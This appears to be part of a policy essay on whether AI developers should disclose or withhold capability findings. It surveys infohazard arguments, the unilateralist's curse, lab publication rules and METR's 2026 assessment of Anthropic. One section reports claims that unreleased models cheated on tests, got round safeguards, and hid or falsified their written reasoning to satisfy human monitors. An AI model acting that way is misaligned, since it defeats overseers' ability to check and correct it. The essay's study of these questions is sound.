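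One commenter pointed out that this calculation assumes there will be a "later". If the next jump could itself cause a catastrophe, the lost time might never be recovered. The argument also weakens as AI improves. Christiano put the highest value on time close to the arrival of very powerful systems, and a laboratory that has just seen a capability jump may already be in that period. Speeding up its rivals would then shorten the period he considered most valuable.

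Another reason he didn't fear progress in agents was that he expected them to work in steps that people could read and check, which would let developers reach a given capability with smaller, less opaque models. A critic replied that developers would instead train whole agents by trial and reward on complicated tasks, which would make them very hard to inspect. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter noted that the value of understanding AI systems doesn't depend on whether better agents are safe.

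One commenter worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. The team replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made the models harder to compare. Either format lets a government see what AI can do while revealing less about each developer's position. Neither would hide much after a real jump, though, because most people in the industry could guess whose model was responsible.

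### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Christiano was concerned with public ignorance in general, while *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers what a small group might do in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that a developer would train one before 2030, and that it would keep the system secret for some months by default. He guessed that developers already waited three to nine months to announce new capabilities. He expected the leaders to wait longer with AGI while they used it to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

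Under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. Kokotajlo compares this with the first atomic test, which physicists worried might ignite the atmosphere until they did the calculations and concluded that it would not. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but based less on calculation and more on speculation, because no theory predicts what goals a neural network will develop in training.

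The number of reviewers matters most for faults that a system tries to hide, because one such fault could be catastrophic if everyone misses it. If each reviewer independently had a 2 per cent chance of noticing the fault, 30 reviewers would have a 45 per cent chance of finding it and 300 would have a more than 99 per cent chance. Real reviewers are not independent, and colleagues who share an employer, tools and a deadline tend to overlook the same things. Outsiders are therefore more valuable than the same number of extra staff, provided they can examine the model closely enough to have a chance of finding the fault.

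Even if the system did exactly what its makers wanted, secrecy would be dangerous because it would give a few people enormous power. Kokotajlo worries that they might deliberately seize power, but also about smaller temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and could ask their AI how to avoid one. He does not think telling the White House would solve this. A president who was in on the secret might treat an employee as a traitor for exposing the project. The people whose lives were at risk could neither consent to the project nor object to it.

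Kokotajlo used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, which is close to the argument for withholding. He now thinks that rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out about them through spying, and notes that during the Manhattan Project, Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies disclose more about their models while keeping the weights secret. Once its systems reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish the best results of its internal models. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those models under heavy monitoring, and would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Employees could openly criticise the safety case without the company's prior approval. Kokotajlo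 admits that this would inform some bad actors sooner, but he thinks it would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of the models and their risks.

One reader objected that these disclosures could greatly speed up rivals. Internal scores and employees' accounts would point rivals towards promising research and help them raise very large investments, and access to the models would let them distil the results. The reader also doubted the comparison with Soviet spying, since American companies probably don't spy on one another as successfully as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos.

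The three routes differ in how easily a company could block them. Distillation requires a large volume of the model's outputs. Epoch AI puts the figure for distilling R1 at about 4 billion tokens, which is 400,000 tokens, or a few novels' worth, from each of 10,000 researchers. But most researchers would not take part. If 100 did, and the company limited each to a million tokens a month, collecting 4 billion would take them 40 months. Kokotajlo's plan is therefore fairly safe from distillation if the company enforces limits.

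Leaks about research direction are harder to prevent. An employee who explains why a model seems dangerous may have to mention how the company trained it. A company could ask staff to leave such details out, but it would then be vetting their criticism, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

Increased investment is the hardest effect of disclosure to prevent, because the same news that makes voters take AI seriously also leads a rival's board to release more money. Kokotajlo's answer depends on rivals already working as fast as they can. Google was not doing so before ChatGPT, and some companies may not be now.

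A defender of the plan answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, but the public does not, and anyone can dismiss a rumour as hype until a credible source confirms it. If so, publication would inform the public more than it informed rivals. The defender also stressed that if every company must disclose, rather than one volunteering, each learns about its competitors as well as informing them, so none gives up its advantage for nothing. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would have the opposite effect. For example, a company that fears lawsuits and bad headlines might put its effort into avoiding embarrassment.

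### Secrets that protect their keepers

A person who withholds an idea as too dangerous to share also prevents anyone from finding out that it is wrong. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) reports often hearing alignment researchers mention supposedly very hazardous ideas. When they told him what the ideas were, they turned out to be several years old and publicly available, with only mixed success. The researchers had not discovered this because they saw no point in searching the literature or running an experiment for an idea they did not intend to use.

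Researchers rarely publish ideas that failed, which makes it easier to overrate a secret one. An approach that seems new may be one that several doctoral students tried and dropped. Keeping a dangerous idea secret also makes a person look clever and responsible, and nobody can disprove an idea they haven't heard. Beren compares this to a market in which it is impossible to "short an infohazard", so the idea stays overvalued.

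Leaders can also use the label "information hazard" to exert power inside an organisation. They can defend a decision by saying that the reasons are too hazardous to reveal, stop employees from comparing notes about misconduct, or threaten those who speak out. Bostrom made a similar point about special interests. Beren adds that this can happen because the senior people who benefit from secrecy usually also decide what must stay secret.

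He would let people call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it passes four tests:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. People in the field don't already know it.
4. It is purely about capabilities, with no particular value for safety.

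The researcher with the surprising mathematics score can apply these tests to her own result. Her model is a real system at scale, but she doesn't yet know whether the score is genuine, so she can't show that it passes the first two. She also can't tell whether rivals have seen the same thing. The score clearly fails the fourth test, because a government or a safety team would want to know about it. The training change that produced the score might pass all four. Beren himself says that someone who finds a completely new technique that makes training 100 times faster should generally not share it.

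One critic thought the second test was too strict. Early rockets would have looked useless beside the best aeroplanes, and a missing piece of a new kind of AI might do nothing impressive until somebody found the other pieces. He also thought the danger depends on the speaker and the audience. Random people often propose the next great advance and are ignored, but the same proposal in a leading scientist's keynote could redirect a field. He preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would soon publish the idea anyway. If they would, a safety researcher can work on something else in the meantime, and loses little if the idea turns out to be wrong.

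Supporters and critics of secrecy also disagree about how science advances. Beren thinks progress comes from many people building on one another's work, so confining ideas to a few trusted insiders would slow alignment research more than it slows capabilities research. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk who would have discovered little if only professors at elite universities could read the physics of his day. A defender of secrecy replied that a few compact ideas make most later work possible, and others cited Claude Shannon's theory of information as a case where one person supplied those ideas. Both sides may be right about different kinds of information. Shannon's example supports guarding a rare insight into method, but not a test score, which engineers can't apply to their own work.

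Beren's criticism also applies less to a laboratory that has built and tested a model than to someone who has only had an idea, because the laboratory gets results from its experiments even if it publishes nothing. But its leaders have far more power to protect than a lone researcher does.

Secrecy is harder to defend when those who withhold evidence also use it to argue for new laws. *Propaganda or Science* checks every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models, and concludes that none provides good evidence for the ban. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that nobody outside the company could see, and the rest ultimately relied on one experiment without a control group. The ban would have reduced Anthropic's competition from open models, so its private data could not settle the question for a sceptic, even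 if the company was honest.

In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that an organisation with secret evidence must be beyond reproach if it wants to change the law. The participant said it should set out the rest of its reasoning clearly, explain what findings would prove it wrong, and pay knowledgeable opponents to work with it. A defender of the policy paper answered that laws on espionage and nuclear secrets already depend on intelligence that voters can't see, and that only one step in the paper's case relied on dangerous information. Another participant recalled the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

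During the missile gap debate, secret photographs corrected the official estimate but did not persuade the Air Force, which had a stake in the answer. This suggests that secret evidence can support a law if somebody without a stake in the outcome has examined it. That condition is hard to meet when the developer chooses what the examiner may use, which was METR's complaint about Anthropic's redactions.

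People who campaign for a policy also lose allies if they can't explain it. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* is a post about biosecurity work within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. In it, one contributor describes speaking to a sympathetic professor who could not understand how anyone expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature. An AI laboratory that asks a government to slow the whole industry down without giving its reasons would get the same reaction from people who don't already trust it.

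### The gap between internal and released models

The public can test only the models that developers release. On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which described far more powerful models inside both companies. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates contributed to the report. They said that recent advances had shocked researchers and that many employees no longer believed their companies could release the newest models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

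According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model can find more ways to cheat, including getting round safeguards. Researchers had hoped to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy a human monitor.

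Neither company denied that the models exist in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. These replies are compatible with the employees' account, but they don't confirm that any model escaped control in a test. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit before safety.

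The number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story, but it doesn't show how many of the sources had seen a given test or how many colleagues disagreed with them, since people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter. The report names no model and gives no score, failure rate or description of a test that an outsider could repeat. In those respects it resembles the leak about Q*, but it has better support because some of the models' work was already public. Mills mentions hundreds of proofs that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce. Mills also mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to help develop a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and then presented it.

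The proofs showed how capable the models were. The report added information about whether the companies could control them, which is much more useful to the public and probably less useful to a competitor. A rival already knew that strong unreleased models existed and that reinforcement learning improves them. Learning that the models sometimes conceal their reasoning gave it little technical help, though its safety staff gained a reason to look for the same behaviour. The claim that the two leaders were "far more powerful" in private than in public is information about their position in the race, and could still have persuaded a slower company to spend more.

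Politicians reacted at once. Representative Greg Casar called for stronger oversight and said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to put off action until the following year. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price before trading opened that day. There is no evidence that the report caused the fall, but the risk to its share price gives a listed company another reason to dislike such disclosures.

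This benefit of disclosure was real but limited. The report gave Congress a reason to ask questions but not enough detail to write a rule. Legislators could not tell how often the failures occurred, whether they occurred in one company's models or both, or whether the new safety requirements would have prevented them. They could learn this from named witnesses, logs or an outside test, but a second anonymous report might only repeat the first.

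The companies' replies also weaken Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. A company that delays training for security reasons could move faster, and might do so after alarming news about a competitor. If the sources are right about hidden reasoning, Christiano's hope that agents would reason in readable steps also looks less realistic. That would strengthen his case for telling people what models can do, because outsiders who rely on the written reasoning would otherwise trust a check that no longer works.

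Some insiders would keep the best models inside the companies because of the danger. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which outsiders would get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Criminals could not misuse the full model, and rivals could not easily distil it. That is a serious reason not to release a dangerous system, but it does not justify concealing that the system exists. The researchers behind the warnings also see risks in testing and using such models internally. If they are right, a government that asks for information only after a release will miss part of the danger.

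This arrangement would also widen the gap that Kokotajlo fears. The companies could use their strongest models to speed up their own research while everyone else judged AI by weaker ones. A release shows the public, belatedly, what a developer has built. If developers stop releasing their best models, outsiders will learn about them only what the companies choose to announce and employees are willing to leak.

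### Which audiences need which information

The benefits that count against premise 5 come from different people, who need different information. A safety researcher needs more than a press release to find a hidden fault, but a voter has no use for technical detail such as a model's test logs.

| Audience | Information it needs | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislators | What the best internal models can do, whether the developer can control them, and who has checked | Demand hearings, rules or a pause |
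| Government evaluators | Access to the exact model, all test results including unremarkable ones, and records of incidents | Confirm or correct the claim and prepare defences |
| Outside safety researchers | Monitored access to the model and the developer's safety case | Find faults that the developer missed |
| Safety staff at other developers | How a model evaded a test or safeguard, and what exposed it | Look for the same fault in their own models |
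| Employees throughout the laboratory | The capability and safety findings that their leaders have seen | Notice mistakes and object before a decision is final |

None of the groups in the table needs the full method for producing a capability jump. Evaluators and safety researchers may need parts of it, such as whether training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, but the public can judge whether to worry without knowing how to build the system. Premise 5 is therefore much more plausible for details of the method than for news that a dangerous capability exists.

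Voters and legislators can do little with a claim that nobody has checked, so they depend on evaluators. They also need the information early enough to affect what happens. If a laboratory plans to use its new model to automate research, they need to know before that work begins, which may be long before the model is released.

A useful first report from the researcher with the mathematics score would state which version of the model she tested, which problems it solved, how she graded the answers and what she has not yet ruled out. An evaluator could start checking the result immediately. The public would gain little from hearing about the score before someone had checked the grading script, but would have a strong claim to know if the score was confirmed and the laboratory could not show that it had the model under control.

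## Rules that laboratories and research groups adopted

The researcher with the mathematics score is probably not the only person who knows about it. Suppose nine colleagues have also seen the result, and it should stay secret for now. If each of the ten independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. There is therefore about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish, even though each is a fairly good judge.

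Laboratories and research groups have written rules partly so that the person most eager to publish does not decide for everyone. Some also feared misuse or wanted to keep a commercial lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this problem its name. In their model, N people each estimate how much good an action, such as publishing, would do for everyone. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if her estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, let p be the chance that one person's error makes it look positive. The chance that at least one person acts is then

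1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 per cent. One of the paper's examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. Each had chosen not to reveal it. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine then pieced it together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

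The 65 per cent figure assumes the ten colleagues make their mistakes independently. People who read the same test log and discuss it tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the figure towards 10 per cent. Rival laboratories that have made the same discovery are probably more independent than colleagues are.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone who wants to serve the common good, and knows that others could take the same action, should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. She could pool evidence with the others, although that evidence may be the secret whose spread is in dispute. She could also ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so if her estimate of the action's value is above 0. The threshold rises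 to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasises that people who understand the problem can allow for it in this way. Otherwise she can defer to the group by following an existing law or custom, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go.

If the ten colleagues voted, they would almost certainly keep the secret, because at least six of them would have to make the same mistake to reveal it. The chance of that is less than 0.02 per cent.

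But the majority may be wrong. Suppose that publishing would do much good, and that each of the ten has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing this. The result would be published 97 per cent of the time if any one of them may publish it, but only 5 per cent of the time if a majority must agree. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. One solution is for the researcher to imagine that the people affected by the decision also have a vote, and to ask whether the public would want to know about her result if it understood the risks.

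*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people are already too reluctant to act alone, because they feel loyal to their group and fear losing money or promotion. One commenter replied that modern technology makes some mistakes global and irreversible, so past successes are a poor guide. Another noted that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good, but most of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. The same doubt arises in a laboratory whose staff own shares in it. If nine colleagues want to keep quiet, a researcher there can't tell how much of their caution comes from fear of a race and how much from concern for the value of their shares.

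### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up founded in London in late 2021, published an unusually detailed set of rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI development, not information that would merely embarrass the company. It limits who knows a secret even within the company, because the risk of a leak grows with each person who knows. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent, rising to 74 per cent if each person's chance is 99 per cent.

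Conjecture's policy treats code, techniques and theories as hazardous if they make training faster. It also forbids staff to let outsiders learn that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique of this kind. Such news would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

| Level | Who may know | How it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every person on the project and the company's "infohazard coordinator" agree to make it private |
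| Private | Groups named in a document, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every person on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | – |

When a project begins, its leader and the coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, choose a level together. Leahy has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as a secret.

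A member of a secret project who wants to tell someone new first speaks to the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. If anyone does, Leahy decides. If they all agree, he can still refuse, but only if he has private information that counts against the newcomer. Members may tell outsiders only facts that all members have approved in writing. They should share secrets aloud where they can, instead of in messages or documents. If somebody asks directly, members should admit that they are following a policy of hiding some information and explain why.

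Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job immediately. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must show his reasons to everyone who knew the secret. If he is the suspect, another senior manager decides. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, particularly in the first few months, and encouraged staff to report them quickly.

These rules make it very unlikely that one overconfident employee will publish something without approval. But because every member must agree to a release, one overcautious employee can block it. If ten people must consent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a release that should go ahead, the information stays secret about 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The problem gets worse as a team grows, so the projects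 known to the most people are the hardest to open up.

The policy works better for a training technique than for evidence of danger. Under it, the researcher could show her result to a government evaluator only by adding him to the access list, and her chief executive could refuse. The evaluator would also have little to check if she and her colleagues had not written down their findings.

The policy was clearly meant to slow the race, since Conjecture said it feared bringing AGI closer. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because nobody can count the leaks it prevented or judge whether the hidden ideas would have helped anyone. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous critics, compares the policy with the way hedge funds and classified projects separate their teams. The critics found Conjecture's main research plan hard to assess because the company was withholding the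 details. They also worried that only the chief executive could see all of the company's work, so staff might not know whether it was adding to the risk from AI. Conjecture said that many organisations expressed support for the policy but none publicly committed to a similar one.

### MIRI's default of silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made a similar choice four years earlier. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

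Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, could not predict whether its work would help people build more capable AI. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to direct an intelligent system towards a goal. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which lets a programmer work out how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be but doesn't make the calculation faster, in which case MIRI should spread them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which is not enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. It might take years to find out which comparison was right, so Soares wanted to be able to delay publication for a long time.

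His other reasons had little to do with rivals. Writing papers took time, and half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. Some researchers also avoided new ideas because they would have to consider each idea's dangers before mentioning it to anyone. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group.

Soares therefore moved the safety check to before MIRI made an idea public, instead of before a researcher shared it with a colleague. Conjecture later restricted sharing between colleagues as well. MIRI's approach lets more people notice errors in a secret idea, but it also lets more people leak it.

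Soares expected the policy to have significant drawbacks for MIRI, including harder recruitment and fundraising and less scientific criticism of its work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would produce evidence about the consequences.

The evidence is discouraging but hard to interpret. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. According to a later MIRI strategy update, he wrote in December 2020 that it had "largely failed". By the time of that update, MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

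MIRI's work might have failed even without secrecy, since Soares had always called it speculative. But if the ideas led nowhere, keeping them secret can hardly have slowed anyone down, and outside critics might have found the problems sooner. The early optimism fits Beren's argument that people overrate ideas nobody else can test. However, MIRI's leaders recognised the failure themselves within about three years of starting.

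### GPT-2's staged release

In its charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The best-known early case came in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

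OpenAI hoped to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Outside partners took on some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a University of Oregon project on bias and a University of Texas at Austin project on detecting the model's writing. OpenAI said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the August version, could change its plan to release the largest model.

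The rule was meant to prevent misuse and was badly suited to slowing a race. OpenAI kept the weights private but disclosed what kind of model it had built and how well it worked. By August, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these replications had made the withholding pointless. Larger language models from other developers were available by November, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

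Some of the five groups followed the example and staged their own releases. Leahy, then a student, partially replicated GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed releasing his version because of safety concerns.

It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, found minimal evidence of misuse. That could mean the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's text could seem as credible as New York Times articles, so the concern had some basis. Without a comparable model released all at once, nobody could measure what the staged release had achieved.

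The secrecy also attracted attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the company to open-source the model, describes a flurry of reports that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". A developer that wanted to avoid spurring on its rivals would have done better to withhold the model without announcing why.

A staged release is useful only while the developer controls the later stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service ahead of the planned release of the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

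### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more prominent reason than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He argued that if AGI will be extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source" (Fox Business, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*).

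In the same report, OpenAI said it was concerned that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. This rule might have helped to reduce that danger, which OpenAI called "acceleration risk". The company had hired forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research and testing, and it launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

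The company also acknowledged that limiting publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a striking new capability. This had happened a few months earlier with ChatGPT, which the company had launched as a modest research preview.

The report omitted method information but revealed a good deal about existence and position. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on professional examinations and many standard tests. It also said it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. In the race models, that could make the race look more decisive and so encourage rivals to spend more.

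The details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 may not have stayed secret for long. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's architecture and training costs, but OpenAI did not confirm them. Google and Anthropic each released a model that matched or beat GPT-4 on many standard tests in early 2024, about a year after its launch. DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, about which OpenAI had published much more. But GPT-4 was far more expensive to train, so the longer gap does not show that secrecy slowed anyone down.

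In August 2025, after Sutskever had left, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, departing from his view that open-sourcing was unwise. It kept its most advanced models closed.

### Anthropic and the first Claude

Of the major companies' policies, Anthropic's early one was the closest to the argument for withholding. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, contrasts this statement with the field's tradition of openness. Anthropic did publish safety research, but an employee said that it weighed the expected benefit against the risk of acceleration in each case and had a formal review for difficult ones.

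The company also applied this caution to a product, its model Claude. It had trained the first version by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It made Claude available to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in mid-2022 is better evidence of a wish to slow the race than most corporate statements, because Anthropic probably gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. It also had a use for the extra time. Releasing Claude then might have alarmed Google several months before ChatGPT did, although nobody knows whether Claude would have caused the same excitement. Once ChatGPT was available, keeping Claude private could no longer prevent this. At best, Anthropic delayed the rush to release chatbots by about half a year, until OpenAI released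 ChatGPT.

Anthropic later stopped holding back in this way. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models on most common benchmarks. It kept many of its methods private, but selling a leading model gives rivals a reason to hurry even if the company publishes no paper. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, mainly because of the risk of misuse. It later cut material from METR's report because of its original concern about acceleration.

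### Google's limit on papers

In early 2023, Google decided to hold back AI papers until it had a chance to use their findings in its own products, according to people familiar with the decision who spoke to the Washington Post. Its researchers had published hundreds of AI papers since 2019, as well as the 2017 paper on the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses. Fox Business, summarising the Post's report, attributes the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI to develop ChatGPT.

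Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, had given a more safety-minded reason for secrecy when he suggested to *Time* that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. But the rule itself was about products, and Google also introduced new performance measures to turn research into products faster. A researcher who wanted to publish now had a reason to help Google release something first, so the rule could have intensified the race even as it kept ideas from competitors.

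In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo could preserve a lead for a few months if rivals don't make the same discovery in the meantime, but there is no public measurement of how often they have. Rivals who know of the embargo may also guess that a subject is strategic when papers on it stop appearing.

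### When other developers have different rules

The companies wrote these rules for themselves, so a careful developer's silence did not bind a reckless one that had made the same discovery. Wasil and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to this problem. Even if 90 per cent of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the remaining 10 per cent may be the most likely to deploy a powerful system. They argue that secrecy at the leading laboratories can still help, by keeping knowledge from reckless developers and giving the leaders more time to work on safety. They acknowledge that this depends on the leaders being fairly responsible.

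They recommend that each laboratory form a review board from its safety and security teams, and that staff complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. A laboratory would store sensitive findings in a private repository that records the date of each one, so that researchers could later prove they were first, as physicists could under Breit's 1940 arrangement.

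An internal board would check the judgement of a single enthusiastic researcher, but its members would still work for the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time. A company that wanted to keep a new model secret could still avoid the board by not starting a staged release.

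## Two opposite decisions in November 2026: Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's loss figures

Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, on condition that it could remove any non-public information from what they published. Under these terms, METR was free to publish an unflattering conclusion but might be unable to show the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Seventeen days later, OpenAI published loss figures, which AI companies usually keep private.

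### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its own successors, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR thought diminishing returns would probably prevent a large acceleration unless Anthropic had greatly increased something besides computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening.

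Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress, headcounts and staff surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Its conclusions therefore depend on records and interviews that Anthropic provided.

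Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those that someone can clearly define and grade), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Across that range, a year of progress at the October 2026 rate would equal about 16 months to three years at the earlier rate.

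The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

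METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public evidence is therefore good for some acceleration but weaker for a doubling. METR's confidence in the doubling comes partly from material that readers cannot see.

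The unreleased models make a large difference to the estimate. METR's public report covers three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could describe Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. With the internal models included, the faster trend appears to have continued. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes the newer models.

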